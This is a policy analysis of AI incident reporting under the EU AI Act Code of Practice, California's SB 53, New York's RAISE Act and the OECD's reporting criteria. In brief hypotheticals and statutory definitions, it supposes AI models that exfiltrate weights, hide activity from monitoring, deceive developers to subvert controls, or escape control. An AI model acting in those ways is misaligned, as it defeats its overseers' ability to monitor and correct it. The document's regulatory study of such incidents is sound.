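The rule covers all relevant information that a signatory gathers under Commitment 9, including information it never sends to the AI Office. It is subject to other EU law, such as data protection law, which might require a provider to delete or anonymise personal details in a user's conversations sooner.

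A retention rule is of little use if nobody recorded the information. Recital 115 of the Act, as reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events*, describes a provider tracking an incident after its model has caused one. Recital (j) of the Code justifies tracking before anything serious has happened, on the grounds that the relevant information may already be lost, overwritten or fragmented by the time a provider learns of an incident.

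### No admission of wrongdoing

In the same recital, signatories recognise that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". The Article 73 form ends with a similar statement. Hennis argues that the recital removes an incentive to read the reporting threshold narrowly, and he thinks it may help explain why OpenAI reported an event in 2026 that did not clearly meet the Act's definition of a serious incident.

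The recital covers the act of reporting, not what the report says. If a provider writes under root cause that it knew about a faulty safeguard and did not fix it, it has still given the AI Office evidence of a possible breach. The recital also does not promise immunity from fines or bind a court that hears a victim's claim for damages. act legal compares it to data protection law, where notifying the authorities of a data breach does not automatically lead to sanctions, but adds that it remains to be seen whether the principle will hold in practice.

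Companies that haven't signed the Code can't rely on the recital in the same way, because it records what signatories recognise. They could still argue that a legally required report should not count as an admission of wrongdoing, and that seems a good argument even without the recital.

### Near misses in the Code

The AI Act never uses the term "near miss". The Code's glossary defines it as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Hennis counts three measures that use the term, all outside Commitment 9, but misses a fourth, in item 9 of the incident report.

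The other three mostly concern the provider's own risk management:

- Under Measure 2.1, a provider takes near misses into account when it lists the risks that its model could pose.
- Under Measure 1.3, near misses are a reason to reassess its safety framework, the document that sets out how it manages those risks, if they suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable.
- Under Measure 7.6, near misses are a possible reason to update the Model Report.

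All three also cover near misses with similar models, so a provider may have to act on a competitor's narrow escape.

Through Measure 7.6, the AI Office can learn of a near miss that no serious incident has followed. Signatories give the Office access to an updated Model Report within five business days of confirming the update, with a changelog that explains the reason for it. This route is much slower and less certain than an incident report, because a provider has to update the Model Report only if it has reason to believe that the near miss has materially undermined its case for accepting the model's risks, and it has a "reasonable amount of time" to do so.

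Hennis concludes that frontier providers already run something close to a two-tier system, with a high threshold for reporting and a much lower one for tracking. The Code supports this less clearly than he suggests. Measure 2.1 refers to information about near misses "pursuant to Commitment 9", which implies that the commitment requires providers to log them. But Commitment 9 mentions near misses only as an example of data connected to a serious incident. A provider could therefore conclude that it has no duty to log a near miss unless a serious incident follows, and by then the data may be gone. The broader reading, that providers must log near misses either way, is probably better because it fits the warning in recital (j) about lost information and because the Code is meant to be read in light of its purpose.

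Item 9 covers only patterns from post-market monitoring, which the glossary limits to the time between a model's release and its retirement. If a model tries to copy its weights to an outside server during a test before release, and a firewall stops it, the attempt falls outside item 9. If the same model succeeds six months after release, investigators would want to know about the earlier attempt, but the provider would have to mention it under the chain of events or the root cause instead.

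The AI Office may make item 9 more specific. In February 2026 it set up a Signatory Taskforce to help companies apply the Code coherently, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Establishment of the Signatory Taskforce of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. At the taskforce's meeting on 17 July, the AI Office discussed how information about the real-world use and behaviour of models could support post-market monitoring, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. If providers recorded near misses in an agreed way, the AI Office could compare the data they submit.

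## The California and New York state reports

The EU form for high-risk systems has 47 blanks for contact details alone. California and New York each require only four items of information, which the two laws word identically. In outline, they are:

1. when the incident happened
2. why it counts as a critical safety incident
3. a "short and plain statement" of what happened
4. whether internal use of a frontier model was involved

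California's list is in section 22757.13(a) of its Business and Professions Code. The state added that section in 2025 through SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. New York's list is in section 1422 of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Since the lists are identical, the main differences lie in how the two states receive, protect and use the reports.

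| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Cal OES | DIGIT, an office within the Department of Financial Services |
| Registration | None | Large frontier developers |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the office agrees to |
| Public records requests | Reports are exempt | Reports are exempt |
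| Annual summary of incidents | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |
| Power to make rules about reports | Only to recognise federal requirements | Broader |

Both states classify a frontier developer as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents.

### What the four items record

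Both lists have one date, with no separate start and end. If a model hides some of its activity from its developer's monitoring software for six weeks before an engineer notices, the developer could reasonably give the first day or the last. Neither list includes the day the developer found out, although the deadline in both states depends on what the developer knew and when. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide, advises companies to record when they learned the relevant facts, who assessed the event and when they made decisions about reporting, but a company could keep all of these records without sending any to the state.

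The second item collects some of the same information as the harm boxes on the Article 73 form. The definition of a critical safety incident has four categories, and a developer would normally explain which one applies. Two of the four require a death or bodily injury, so a developer reporting under either has to mention that someone was killed or injured. One injury is enough to qualify, so a developer whose model injured thirty people could complete this item without giving the number.

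This item is awkward for a developer that isn't sure whether an incident qualifies. The EU form lets a provider send an initial report and later close the case as non-reportable. The state lists have no such option, so a developer that reports out of caution has to give reasons why the incident qualifies and can at best explain its doubts in the text.

The third item uses the phrase "a short and plain statement", which federal court rules also use for what a plaintiff must write to start a lawsuit. A plaintiff's statement can be short because each side can demand documents from the other later. The reporting sections of the two state laws have no such second stage. A developer that learns more after its first report may file an amended one, but neither law requires it to.

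The fourth item has a yes-or-no answer, but neither law defines "internal use". Both define "deploy" to exclude giving outsiders access to a model mainly to develop or evaluate it. If an outside testing firm loses control of an unreleased model, the developer could defend answering yes, because it had not deployed the model, or no, because its own staff were not using it.

The answer may also affect who can read the report. Under the California statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, Cal OES must restrict "any reports related to internal use of frontier models" to staff with a specific need to know. The rule is in a subdivision about the periodic summaries, but its wording is broad enough to cover an incident report with a "yes" under the fourth item. New York has a similar rule, but it requires "all reasonable precautions" instead of California's "all necessary precautions".

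Neither list includes the model's name, the cause of the incident, the developer's response or any other authorities the developer has notified. A developer can include these details in the statement, but a report without them still covers the four items.

When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must warn an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Neither law lists what this warning must contain, so it requires even less detail than the ordinary report. In New York the developer must also file the ordinary report, according to official guidance summarised in Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

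### The Cal OES portal

The California Cybersecurity Integration Center, part of Cal OES, takes reports through a secure online portal. The Cal OES page has a link and a QR code for the portal but does not show the portal's questions, so it provides no form to compare with the EU templates.

The portal probably has more than four questions. The statute requires the reporting mechanism to include the four items but does not rule out others, and Cal OES could do little with a report that lacked the company's name, which is not among the four. It is less clear whether a developer would have to answer the additional questions, because the statute does not mention them.

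Members of the public can use the same portal. The statute lists the same four items for them, but an outsider will find two of them hard to answer. A nurse who suspects that an AI model contributed to a patient's death can give the date and describe what happened. She is unlikely to know the legal definition of a critical safety incident, or whether the developer was using the model internally. Cal OES and the New York office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review reports from the public.

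California also encourages developers to report incidents with foundation models that are not frontier models, such as a broadly capable model trained with less compute than the threshold. New York's law has no such provision. To tell these voluntary reports from the required ones, Cal OES would have to add a question or read the statement carefully.

The California Department of Technology has an online form that people could confuse with the portal. The form collects input on the department's required yearly recommendation about whether to update the definitions that decide which models and companies the law covers. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page warns people not to put confidential information on the form and directs them to the Cybersecurity Integration Center to report an incident.

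### Summaries of risks from internal use

Large frontier developers also send both states summaries of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

An earlier version of the California bill would have required developers to publish risk assessments for internal models. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the switch to confidential summaries among several changes that answered opponents' concerns.

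Both states require a summary every three months by default. A developer in California can set a different reasonable schedule by informing Cal OES in writing, while in New York the office has to agree to the change. According to National Law Review, guidance from New York's Department of Financial Services makes quarterly summaries due 30 days after the quarter ends, so a summary for January to March 2027 would be due by 30 April.

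The summaries could help officials interpret a short incident report. Suppose a developer reports in May that a coding agent used only by its own staff has escaped the company's control and caused an injury. Officials could check whether the April summary covered that possibility and how likely the developer thought it was. Neither law provides a reference number to link the two documents, but so few companies are involved that officials could match them by hand.

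The duty covers summaries of "any assessment", so a developer that assessed nothing in a given quarter may have nothing to send. Doing this repeatedly would soon raise questions, because both laws also require large developers to publish and comply with a safety framework describing how they assess and manage risks from internal use.

### Who can see the reports

A journalist can't obtain an incident report from either state through a public records request. California exempts the reports from its Public Records Act, along with the internal-use summaries and the whistleblower reports of employees whose work involves the risk of critical safety incidents. New York exempts incident reports from its freedom of information law, Article 6 of the Public Officers Law.

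New York's exemption for the internal-use summaries has a small drafting problem. In the New York State Senate text, the exemption covers reports of assessments "pursuant to" section 1421, but the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. California puts the equivalent duty in the earlier of the two corresponding sections, so New York's drafters may have copied the cross-reference without updating it. A court would probably still treat the summaries as exempt, because the law requires a way for developers to submit them confidentially.

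Both states let officials share incident reports with other public bodies, but New York gives them more freedom to do so. In California, Cal OES or the Attorney General may send a report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or an appropriate state agency. They must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. New York's office may send a report to "other governmental entities" and may, but need not, consider the same risks. It must, however, consider sending reports to the state's Attorney General, who can sue developers for failing to report.

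New York could arguably share a report with the EU's AI Office, because "governmental entities" is not limited to American bodies. California's list of recipients includes no foreign bodies.

New York's exemption still applies after the office passes a report to another public body, but only under New York law. A federal agency that received a copy from either state would have to decide under federal law whether to release it.

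The public may learn about incidents mainly through annual summaries. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The law does not expressly require Cal OES to publish this report, but the agency's online *Reports to the Legislature* page includes several reports from the Cybersecurity Integration Center. In August 2026, before the first SB 53 report was due, the page had none.

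New York's annual reports start a year later. They must also include any changes to the law that the office recommends and any other information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* describes the annual report as public, but the statute requires only that the office send it to the governor, legislative leaders and senior members of two committees.

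Both summaries could be uninformative if they cover few incidents. If Cal OES reviews two incidents in a year, for example, totals will mean little, and a description detailed enough to be useful could identify the developer, because few companies train models of this size.

### What the 2026 amendment changed in New York

Some descriptions of the New York report are out of date because they are based on the bill that the legislature passed in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that bill on 19 December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to change it. She signed the amendment, S. 8828, on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment repealed the earlier article of the law and replaced it with a new one.

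New York's 2025 bill required three items in the report: the date, the reasons and the plain statement (National Law Review, *New York's RAISE Act*, January 2026). The amendment added the item on internal use, which New York probably took from California's 2025 law, SB 53. California may have taken the first three items from New York's bill, since New York's legislature passed it three months before California enacted SB 53.

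The amendment also changed who has to report incidents. Under the 2025 bill, the duty applied to "large developers", which Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* describes as companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. The amended law has no spending threshold, so a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations for $60 million has to report incidents even if its revenue is far below $500 million.

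The event that a developer must report also changed, from a "safety incident" to a "critical safety incident", the term in California's law, but the 72-hour reporting limit stayed the same.

The amendment removed some provisions that would have given the state other ways to check a report. The 2025 bill required an annual independent audit of each large developer's safety protocol and let the state see the unredacted protocol. The final law has no third-party audits, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes, and no whistleblower protections. California has no audits either, but protected employees there can report dangers to the Attorney General. New York's officials will therefore depend more on what developers choose to write in the four items.

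### Registration and rules in New York

The New York office is called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. WRFA reported that in September 2026 Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, as deputy director for the RAISE Act. The state opened a registration portal on 10 November, and large frontier developers have until 1 January 2027 to register.

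A developer registers by filing a disclosure statement that lists its business names, its main address and New York offices, its significant owners, and three contacts. It renews the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or ownership of a frontier model changes. Large developers also share the cost of running the office.

Registration makes a short incident report more practical, because DIGIT will already have registered developers' contact details. Smaller frontier developers have to report incidents but do not have to register, so their reports would need to include contact details, which are not among the four items.

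The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, but only from large frontier developers. A smaller developer that fails to report has also broken the law, but it is unclear what the state could do about it. The threat is more immediate for large developers, since the Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to National Law Review.

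DIGIT will receive incident reports through a secure portal, but no account of its launch in November describes an incident form or formal reporting rules. National Law Review mentions only guidance on matters such as the quarterly deadlines and amended reports. Rules may follow, because the law allows the office to make them. PolicyRisk's summary of the bill lists follow-up reports after an incident among the requirements the office could add.

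New York's report could therefore become longer without a new law. Lengthening California's compulsory list would probably require a vote in the Legislature, because the only regulations that section 22757.13 mentions are those that would recognise federal reporting requirements as equivalent.

Illinois' SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, probably also requires an incident report. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes the Illinois requirements as similar to California's, but neither that article nor Infobae specifically mentions an Illinois incident report.

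### Whether four items are enough

The best reason for a short list is that developers must report quickly. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* calls New York's reporting timelines "aggressive". After three days, a developer may know little beyond the date and what seems to have gone wrong, and would have to answer "unknown" to many questions on a longer form. The engineers who could answer the rest may also be trying to contain the incident.

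Free text also suits rare and unfamiliar events. If a model deceives its developer in a way nobody has seen before, a list of causes that officials wrote in 2025 is unlikely to include the right one. Cal OES and DIGIT will also probably receive few enough reports for an official to read each one in full.

Security is another argument for putting less detail in the reports. Hackers target government databases, and a detailed account of how a model got around its developer's monitoring would help anyone who wanted to do the same.

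Politics is probably one reason California's form is shorter than the EU's, since a longer form would have given opponents something else to object to. The committee analysis describes SB 53 as taking a "very light-touch approach", and the bill's sponsors had already narrowed it several times to meet objections.

The main drawback of a short list is that reports may not be comparable. Two developers could report the same kind of incident, one in three sentences and the other in twenty pages, and both would comply. Only the date and the yes-or-no answer on internal use are easy to count. An official could count thefts of model weights, or injured people, only if developers had chosen to mention them. The legislatures aimed to standardise disclosure, but four headings above free text do very little to achieve that.

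The list also seems too short for an emergency office. The Legislature says in SB 53's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) entry, that timely reports should enable the government to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively". An official responding to an incident would first want to know whether the danger was continuing and what the developer was doing about it, but the four items include neither. The corresponding sentence in New York's law mentions only monitoring, which the list suits better.

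The arguments for brevity are strong for a first report but much weaker for later ones. Three months after an incident, engineers are no longer busy containing it, and the developer may well know the cause. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to include the root cause in their final report. California and New York never require developers to report it, even if they know it. A compulsory follow-up report would fill this gap without delaying the first. DIGIT could probably introduce one by rule, while Cal OES has to rely on developers to amend their reports voluntarily.

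## The OECD criteria for describing AI incidents

The OECD published its framework of 29 criteria in February 2025 so that authorities in different countries could collect comparable information. No law requires anyone to complete the criteria, and a report in the OECD's format doesn't by itself fulfil a legal duty anywhere.

### Sources and intended users

Perset and colleagues started from four existing resources:

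- the OECD's 2022 framework for classifying AI systems
- the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI harms and near harms run by the Responsible AI Collaborative
- the OECD's portal on product recalls, which covers 47 jurisdictions
- the AI Incidents Monitor (AIM), the OECD's own database of incidents in the news

The OECD found 88 possible criteria in these four resources. It kept the ten that appeared in at least three of them and added 19 that covered important details the ten left out. Feedback from policymakers and AI experts also influenced the choice, according to the OECD's blog post about the framework, *From deepfake scams to biased AI*.

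None of the four resources is a form that a company fills in for a regulator about its own AI system, which probably explains why an outsider could answer so many of the criteria. A journalist writing about a faulty hiring tool would usually know the country, the industry and the people affected, but not which version of the software was running.

The OECD wants governments and national authorities to use the framework, and wants anyone to be able to submit a report in its format. It presents the criteria as a basis for both compulsory and voluntary schemes, which would complement national rules rather than replace them.

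### The eight groups

Asterisks mark the mandatory criteria.

| Group | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Incident metadata (9) | Title\*; description\*; how the AI system is related to the incident\*; submitter information\*; date of first known occurrence; country; supporting material\*; name and version of the system; organisation that developed or deployed it |
| Harm details (4) | Severity\*; harm type\*; quantification of harm; link to unintended or wrongful use |
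| People and planet (3) | Affected stakeholders; adverse impacts on human or fundamental rights; associated OECD AI Principles |
| Economic context (4) | Industry; business function; link to critical functions or infrastructure; breadth of deployment |
| Data and input (1) | Link to the training data |
| AI model (3) | Link to the AI model; usage rights; link to the interaction of multiple AI systems |
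| Task and output (2) | Tasks; maximum autonomy level |
| Other information (3) | Actions taken; steps to reproduce the incident; additional information |

The seven mandatory criteria are the title, the description, the system's relation to the incident, the submitter's details, supporting material, severity and harm type.

The OECD criteria make the date, the country, the name of the system and the company behind it optional. A report could meet the minimum by saying that a bank's chatbot gave a customer ruinous advice, without saying which bank, when or where. That may be acceptable in a research database, but an authority would struggle to act on it. The OECD seems to have accepted such gaps so that people with partial knowledge could still report. It also expects authorities that build their own forms to make more criteria mandatory where needed.

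The OECD makes supporting material mandatory, which is surprising because the state laws require no evidence and the Code report requires only a description of it. The OECD accepts text, links or uploaded files, so a witness without documents could presumably write down what she saw.

Submitters also give their role, email address and affiliation, and say how they are connected to the incident. The options include working for a public body, working for the organisation that developed or provided the system, being a user and being an affected stakeholder. There is no separate option for staff at a hospital that bought a diagnostic tool. They would probably choose "user", as would a patient who used a chatbot at home, so an analyst would need the affiliation to tell them apart.

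### Severity, harm and the people affected

The OECD's severity list runs from hazard through serious hazard, incident and serious incident to disaster, with "other" as a sixth option. A hazard is, roughly, an event that could plausibly have led to harm. The list combines whether harm happened with how bad it was, so near misses and deaths are rated on the same scale. The Article 73 form has no severity scale because it covers only serious incidents.

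The OECD classifies severity as a multiple-choice criterion, so a submitter could choose both "hazard" and "disaster". An authority that adopts the list would do better to allow only one answer.

Harm type has eight values:

- physical
- psychological
- reputational
- economic or property
- environmental
- public interest or critical infrastructure
- human or fundamental rights
- other

The value "physical" covers both minor injuries and deaths. Only the optional quantification criterion separates the two, with the values economic losses, death, injury, number of affected stakeholders, compensation and other. The OECD makes this criterion multiple-choice too, so if the format is taken literally, a submitter could report that an incident caused deaths but not how many. A working form would need to add number fields.

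The values for "affected stakeholders" are consumers, children, workers, trade unions, business, government, civil society, the general public and other. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) contrasts this list with the European Commission's narrow focus on users. In the hiring tool example, the 8,000 wrongly rejected applicants are more clearly "affected stakeholders" than "users affected". It is less obvious which value applies to them. A job applicant may not yet be a worker, so one submitter could choose "workers" and another "general public".

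The list also has no values for ethnicity, sex or disability. Someone reporting discrimination would have to use the description or the human rights criterion, which is a tick-box with a short answer, to explain who suffered it.

### Sector and scale

The OECD separates the industry in which an incident happened from the business function the system served. It classifies industries with the International Standard Industrial Classification, which many statistical offices use. Its own list of business functions has 14 values, including human resource management, customer service, accounting, and compliance and justice, plus "other".

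Recording industry and business function separately lets an analyst group incidents by either one. If a bank's hiring tool discriminates against women, the industry is finance and the function is human resource management, so the case could be grouped with other AI failures at banks or with hiring failures at factories and hospitals. The closest field on the Article 73 form is the free-text description of the system's intended purpose, and the state lists have nothing similar.

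The critical infrastructure criterion has 15 values plus "other". They range from energy and water supply to education, housing and national defence.

Breadth of deployment is one of only two criteria for which submitters must choose a single answer. A pilot project involves a small group, a narrow deployment covers an area such as a company or a city, a broad one covers a sector or a country, and a widespread one covers several sectors or countries. The answer could help an authority judge how many more people are at risk. One injury from a pilot project may need no action beyond the company's own, but the same fault in a system used across several countries could injure many others before anyone fixes it.

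### Training data, model and task

Three of the technical criteria are tick-boxes for whether the incident was linked to the training data, the AI model or the interaction of several AI systems. Submitters who tick a box explain the link in a short answer. An empty box could mean either "no" or "unknown". Someone outside the company will rarely know whether the training data was at fault, so a count of ticked boxes would probably understate how often it was.

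The box for multiple systems partly addresses Fernández Ashman and colleagues' complaint that incident reporting assumes a single system. An authority could use it to find, for example, every incident in which trading systems reacted to one another. But the framework has no separate fields for what each system did, and Sidhu and colleagues treat how to record each system's contribution as an unsolved question.

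The OECD criteria also have no separate field for the general-purpose model inside a system. A submitter could name it next to the system's name and version, or in the short answer about the model. As with the Article 73 form, an analyst looking for failures involving the same model would have to search open text.

The tasks criterion has eight values besides "other":

- recognition or object detection
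- organisation or recommenders
- event or anomaly detection
- forecasting or prediction
- interaction support or chatbots
- "goal-driven organisation" (probably a slip for "optimisation")
- reasoning with knowledge structures or planning
- content generation

The OECD took most of these values from its 2022 classification framework, and they fit some newer systems poorly. An AI agent that plans a software project, writes the code and installs it could fall under three of them. Submitters can choose several, so two people may describe the same agent differently. Sidhu and colleagues see this as a general problem, because categories tied to a technology go out of date, but revising them often makes it harder to compare incidents over time.

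The autonomy scale has four levels plus "other". At the lowest level, the system only supports a person who acts. At the next, "human-in-the-loop", it usually needs a person's approval. Normally, "human-on-the-loop" means a person supervises and can step in, and "human-out-of-the-loop" means the system acts alone. The criterion records the *maximum* level, so a system that can act alone would presumably get the highest rating even if a person approved the step that caused the harm.

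Usage rights distinguish, for example, fee-based software from open-source software. This detail will rarely help with a single incident, but it could show whether some kinds of harm are more common with systems that anyone can download.

### The system's part in the incident

Submitters must say how the AI system was related to the incident. Perset and colleagues list six possible values, each with at least one example.

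| Value | Kind of link | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cause | Direct | A self-driving car misreads a road signal and crashes |
| Contributing factor | Direct | A traffic system adds to congestion during an emergency |
| Failure to act | Direct | A fraud detector misses suspicious transactions |
| Overreliance and intentional misuse | Indirect | A physician accepts a diagnostic tool's wrong treatment |
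| Human error | Indirect | A data scientist trains a model on flawed data |
| Failure to comply with legal frameworks | Indirect | A system violates data protection law |

Submitters can choose more than one value and add an explanation. The fourth value also covers malicious use, such as using a facial recognition system made for security to secretly watch people. Unfortunately, this puts the physician case and the surveillance case under the same value, even though their remedies are very different. The optional criterion on unintended or wrongful use could separate some of these cases.

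According to Sidhu and colleagues, the OECD asks for detailed causal information from the start, while the Commission leaves definitive root causes to the final report. The OECD's categories are easier to count than free text, but a submitter who reports on the first day may have to guess. The list has no "unknown" option, so "Other" would be the most honest choice for someone who doesn't know yet.

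### Gaps that a law would have to fill

The framework sets no reporting deadline and omits most of the dates an authority would need to enforce one, including the date of the report and the date the company became aware of the incident.

The OECD criteria also don't specify which authority should receive reports. A company could complete all 29 and still have to work out whether to report the incident and, if so, whether to send the report to a national regulator, the AI Office or Cal OES.

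The criteria don't establish an incident's legal status. A submitter who selects "serious incident" is using the OECD's definition, which differs from the AI Act's. No criterion covers whether the system is high-risk under EU law or whether the model exceeds a state's compute threshold. "Failure to comply with legal frameworks" comes closest, but it describes a link between the system and the harm and doesn't determine whether someone must report the incident.

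The OECD framework doesn't require any action after a report, whereas Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. A submitter from the company can describe what the company has done to prevent, mitigate, stop or remedy the harm, but this is optional. The framework also has no report stages, case number or field for a later finding about the cause.

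These omissions are mostly deliberate. Perset and colleagues say the framework defines the format of the data, and they leave the response to each country. They also accept that authorities may need further guidelines to get information about causes and mitigations from people with privileged access.

### Use in the OECD's own database

The OECD planned to test the framework by letting people submit reports to AIM, now called the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. In September 2025 the OECD was still developing this process, according to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A year later it still described AIM as an automated monitor of media discourse that was in beta. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) also relies on news coverage.

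AIM uses many of the criteria, but language models fill them in. According to its methodology, models first decide whether a news event is an incident, a hazard or neither. Another model then uses three articles from different outlets to write the title and summary and fill in details such as harm type, severity and affected stakeholders. This tests whether the categories fit events in the news, but not whether companies or victims would understand the criteria or how often they would leave the optional ones blank.

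The value lists on AIM's search page have also started to diverge from the published ones. The page splits physical harm into death and injury, adds women to the affected stakeholders, and replaces the international industry classification with 22 industries of its own plus "other". The first two changes are improvements, but the third makes it harder to compare AIM's figures with economic statistics.

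### Adoption by governments

As of late 2026, no government seems to have adopted the 29 criteria as its official reporting form. The European Commission has come closest to endorsing them, writing in its draft guidance on Article 73 that its incident monitoring "seeks to align with the OECD framework wherever possible". The Commission doesn't explain when alignment would be impossible. One of its officials, Irina Orssich, co-chaired the OECD expert group that oversaw the framework.

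The OECD's definition of an incident is probably more widely used than its criteria. The Commission quotes the definition in the draft guidance, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) uses the harms listed in it to decide which national rules count as serious-incident reporting. Adopting a definition is easier than adopting the criteria because an authority can do it without redesigning a form.

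Governments were still discussing shared categories in October 2026. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a voluntary pilot for reporting AI failures and near misses across borders, which would start with common incident categories. Finland and Norway said experts would hold talks, but there was no timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026).

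The OECD does not appear to have revised the 29 criteria since 2025. In May 2026 it launched version 2.0 of a different reporting framework (IT-Online, *OECD launches streamlined Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework*, 2026). Companies use that framework to describe how they manage AI risks in general, and the OECD invites them to update their answers every year. More than 50 companies had pledged to complete it, but the pledges don't commit them to reporting incidents.

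## Which events must be reported

The EU, the OECD, California and New York use some of the same words to define reportable events, but a single adjective can determine whether a company has to report an event.

### The harms in the AI Act and the OECD definitions

The OECD said it based its definition partly on the one then proposed for the EU AI Act, according to *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, which compares the wording of the two. Both definitions list four groups of harm, which the European Commission sets out in its draft guidance on Article 73. Italics in the table mark OECD wording that differs from the AI Act's.

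| | AI Act: serious incident | OECD: incident | OECD: serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | Incident or malfunctioning of an AI system | *Event, circumstance or series of events* in the *development, use* or malfunction of *one or more* AI systems | Same as for an incident |
| Health | Death, or serious harm to a person's health | *Injury* or harm to the health of a person *or groups* | Death, or serious harm to the health of a person *or groups* |
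| Critical infrastructure | Serious and irreversible disruption of management or operation | Disruption of management *and* operation | Serious and irreversible disruption of management *and* operation |
| Rights | Infringement of duties under EU law meant to protect fundamental rights | Violation of *human rights*, or breach of duties under *applicable* law meant to protect fundamental, *labour and intellectual property* rights | *Serious* violation or *serious* breach involving the same rights |
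| Property and environment | Serious harm to property or the environment | Harm to property, *communities* or the environment | Serious harm to property, *communities* or the environment |

An ordinary OECD incident has no minimum severity. If a delivery robot bruises a pedestrian's ankle, that is an OECD incident, but not a serious incident under either the OECD's definition or the AI Act's. A ten-minute power cut caused by an AI system is also an OECD incident, whereas the AI Act covers a disruption of critical infrastructure only if it is serious and irreversible.

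"Communities" has no counterpart in the AI Act. AI-generated rumours that turn two neighbourhoods against each other may harm a community without damaging any property.

The EU and OECD definitions differ less on labour and intellectual property than they seem to, because the Commission interprets "fundamental rights" by reference to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects intellectual property and fair working conditions. But many ordinary labour rules are more detailed than anything in the Charter. If a scheduling tool miscalculates overtime pay, that is probably an incident under the OECD definition, but it is debatable whether it counts under the AI Act. The AI Act also covers only duties under EU law, so a breach of a purely national rule doesn't count.

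Read literally, the OECD's "management and operation" would require both to be disrupted. The OECD probably did not intend this.

The definitions also open with different words, "event" in the OECD's and "incident or malfunctioning" in the EU's. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* points out that EU digital laws often use "event" for a situation that could lead to an incident, so an EU lawyer might take the OECD's "event" to mean something milder than the OECD intends. The OECD definition is also broader because it includes harm caused by an AI system's "development". If workers who label violent images for a training set become seriously ill from the experience, the development of an AI system has harmed their health, but it is hard to describe that as an incident or malfunctioning of the system.

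Article 73 does not require anyone to report hazards, the OECD's category for events that could have caused harm but did not.

### Critical safety incidents in California and New York

The American definitions cover fewer harms and are more specific about what the model must have done. California's statute, as reproduced by AGORA, has four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
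- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer's or user's loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, and the way it does so demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Deception does not count if it occurs during a test designed to provoke it, but it could if it appears unexpectedly in a test of something else, such as programming skill.

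"Bodily injury" is a lower threshold than the AI Act's "serious harm" because it has no minimum severity, so a cut finger would qualify. But it probably leaves out mental illness, while the European Commission's draft guidance includes psychological disease that stops a person from carrying out significant life activities.

Catastrophic risk has a list of conduct as well as the size threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. In the incident, the model must do one of three things:

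- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

An ordinary malfunction fits none of these categories. If a frontier model under normal supervision miscalculated the load on a power grid and caused $2 billion in damage, the developer would probably not have to report it in California.

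The statute is less clear about whether the harm itself must exceed the threshold once a catastrophic risk materialises. Suppose a model carries out an autonomous cyberattack that could have cost $3 billion, but engineers limit the damage to $40 million. The developer could argue that the catastrophe never materialised, while an official could argue that the risk did materialise and caused some harm. The developer's reading seems more natural because the statute defines the risk by the size of the loss.

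The statute also does not cover information that is publicly available in similar form from sources other than foundation models, lawful activity of the federal government, or harm to which the model did not materially contribute. "Property" includes intangible property, but a fall in share value does not count, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A cyberattack that reduced a company's market value by $5 billion would therefore have to cause $1 billion of other damage to qualify.

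Earlier versions of both states' laws would have required more reports. The California committee says legislators narrowed certain categories to incidents that result in harm, presumably those on model weights and loss of control, which now cover only incidents that cause death or injury. New York's 2025 bill defined "safety incident" to include events that merely suggested a model could cause critical harm. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* lists unauthorised access to model weights and a model acting autonomously without a user's request among its examples.

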